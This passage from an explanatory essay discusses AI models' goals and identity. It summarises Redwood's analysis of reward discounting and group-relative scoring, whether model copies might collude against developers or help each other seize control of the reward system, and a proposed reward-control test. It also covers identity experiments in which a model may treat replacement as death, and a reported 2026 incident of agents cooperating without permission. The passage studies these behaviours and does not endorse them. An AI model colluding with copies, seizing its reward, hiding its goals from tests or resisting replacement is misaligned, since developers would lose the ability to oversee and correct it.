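Redwood also describes goals narrower than an episode. When reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of an action, it typically uses the action's return, the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

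G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t + 1) + γ² r(t + 2) + ...

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return, so caring about an action's return is the same as caring about the episode's. If rewards also come earlier, the returns can differ, and a model might care only about the return on its present action. Then even its own next action would not be what Redwood calls a "terminal ally", something that unconditionally works towards the same end.

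Some training methods score each attempt at a task against the average of several attempts. If two attempts both earn a reward of 0.6, each is at the average. If the model making one attempt could reduce the other's reward to 0, the average would fall to 0.3, and its own attempt would be 0.3 above average. Redwood suggests that this kind of scoring could produce a model whose goal is to get more reward than its copies. Copies with that goal would be rivals, and might be less likely to collude against their developers.

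Copies with narrow goals may still cooperate. If they reason alike and use the evidential method, each may help because its own choice is evidence of what the others will do, as with the duplicates who bought coupons. They could also make a deal in which some help others seize control of the reward system in exchange for a high reward afterwards. Once in control, the others would have no selfish reason to keep the deal. Redwood finds this only slightly reassuring, because keeping it would require almost nothing of them, so a little concern for the helpers would be enough to make them do it.

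Redwood proposes a test that could distinguish some of these goals. Developers would honestly offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A model that cared only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers then replaced it, while one that cared about later copies should decline to avoid being found out. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model that declines might have no interest in reward. So far the prediction comes from reasoning about idealised models, and Redwood expects real ones to have mixed motives.

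*The Artificial Self* gives more direct experimental evidence that a model's idea of itself affects what it does. It distinguishes several things "I" could refer to, including a single conversation, the weights, a character, a series of related models and all the copies running at once. It reports that telling a model to adopt one of these identities instead of another can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. In terms of centred worlds, the instruction changes i but not u. A model that identifies with its weights may treat replacement by a newer version as death, while one that identifies with the whole series may treat it as growing older. The experiments don't show which identity a model will settle on when its developers give it none.

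Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together without permission. They found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". An agent that wanted reward for every copy might do this, but so might one that expected help in return or had learned to be helpful. To distinguish these motives, one would have to offer an agent the chance to help either a copy of itself or a different model, when helping would reduce its own reward and could bring nothing in return.
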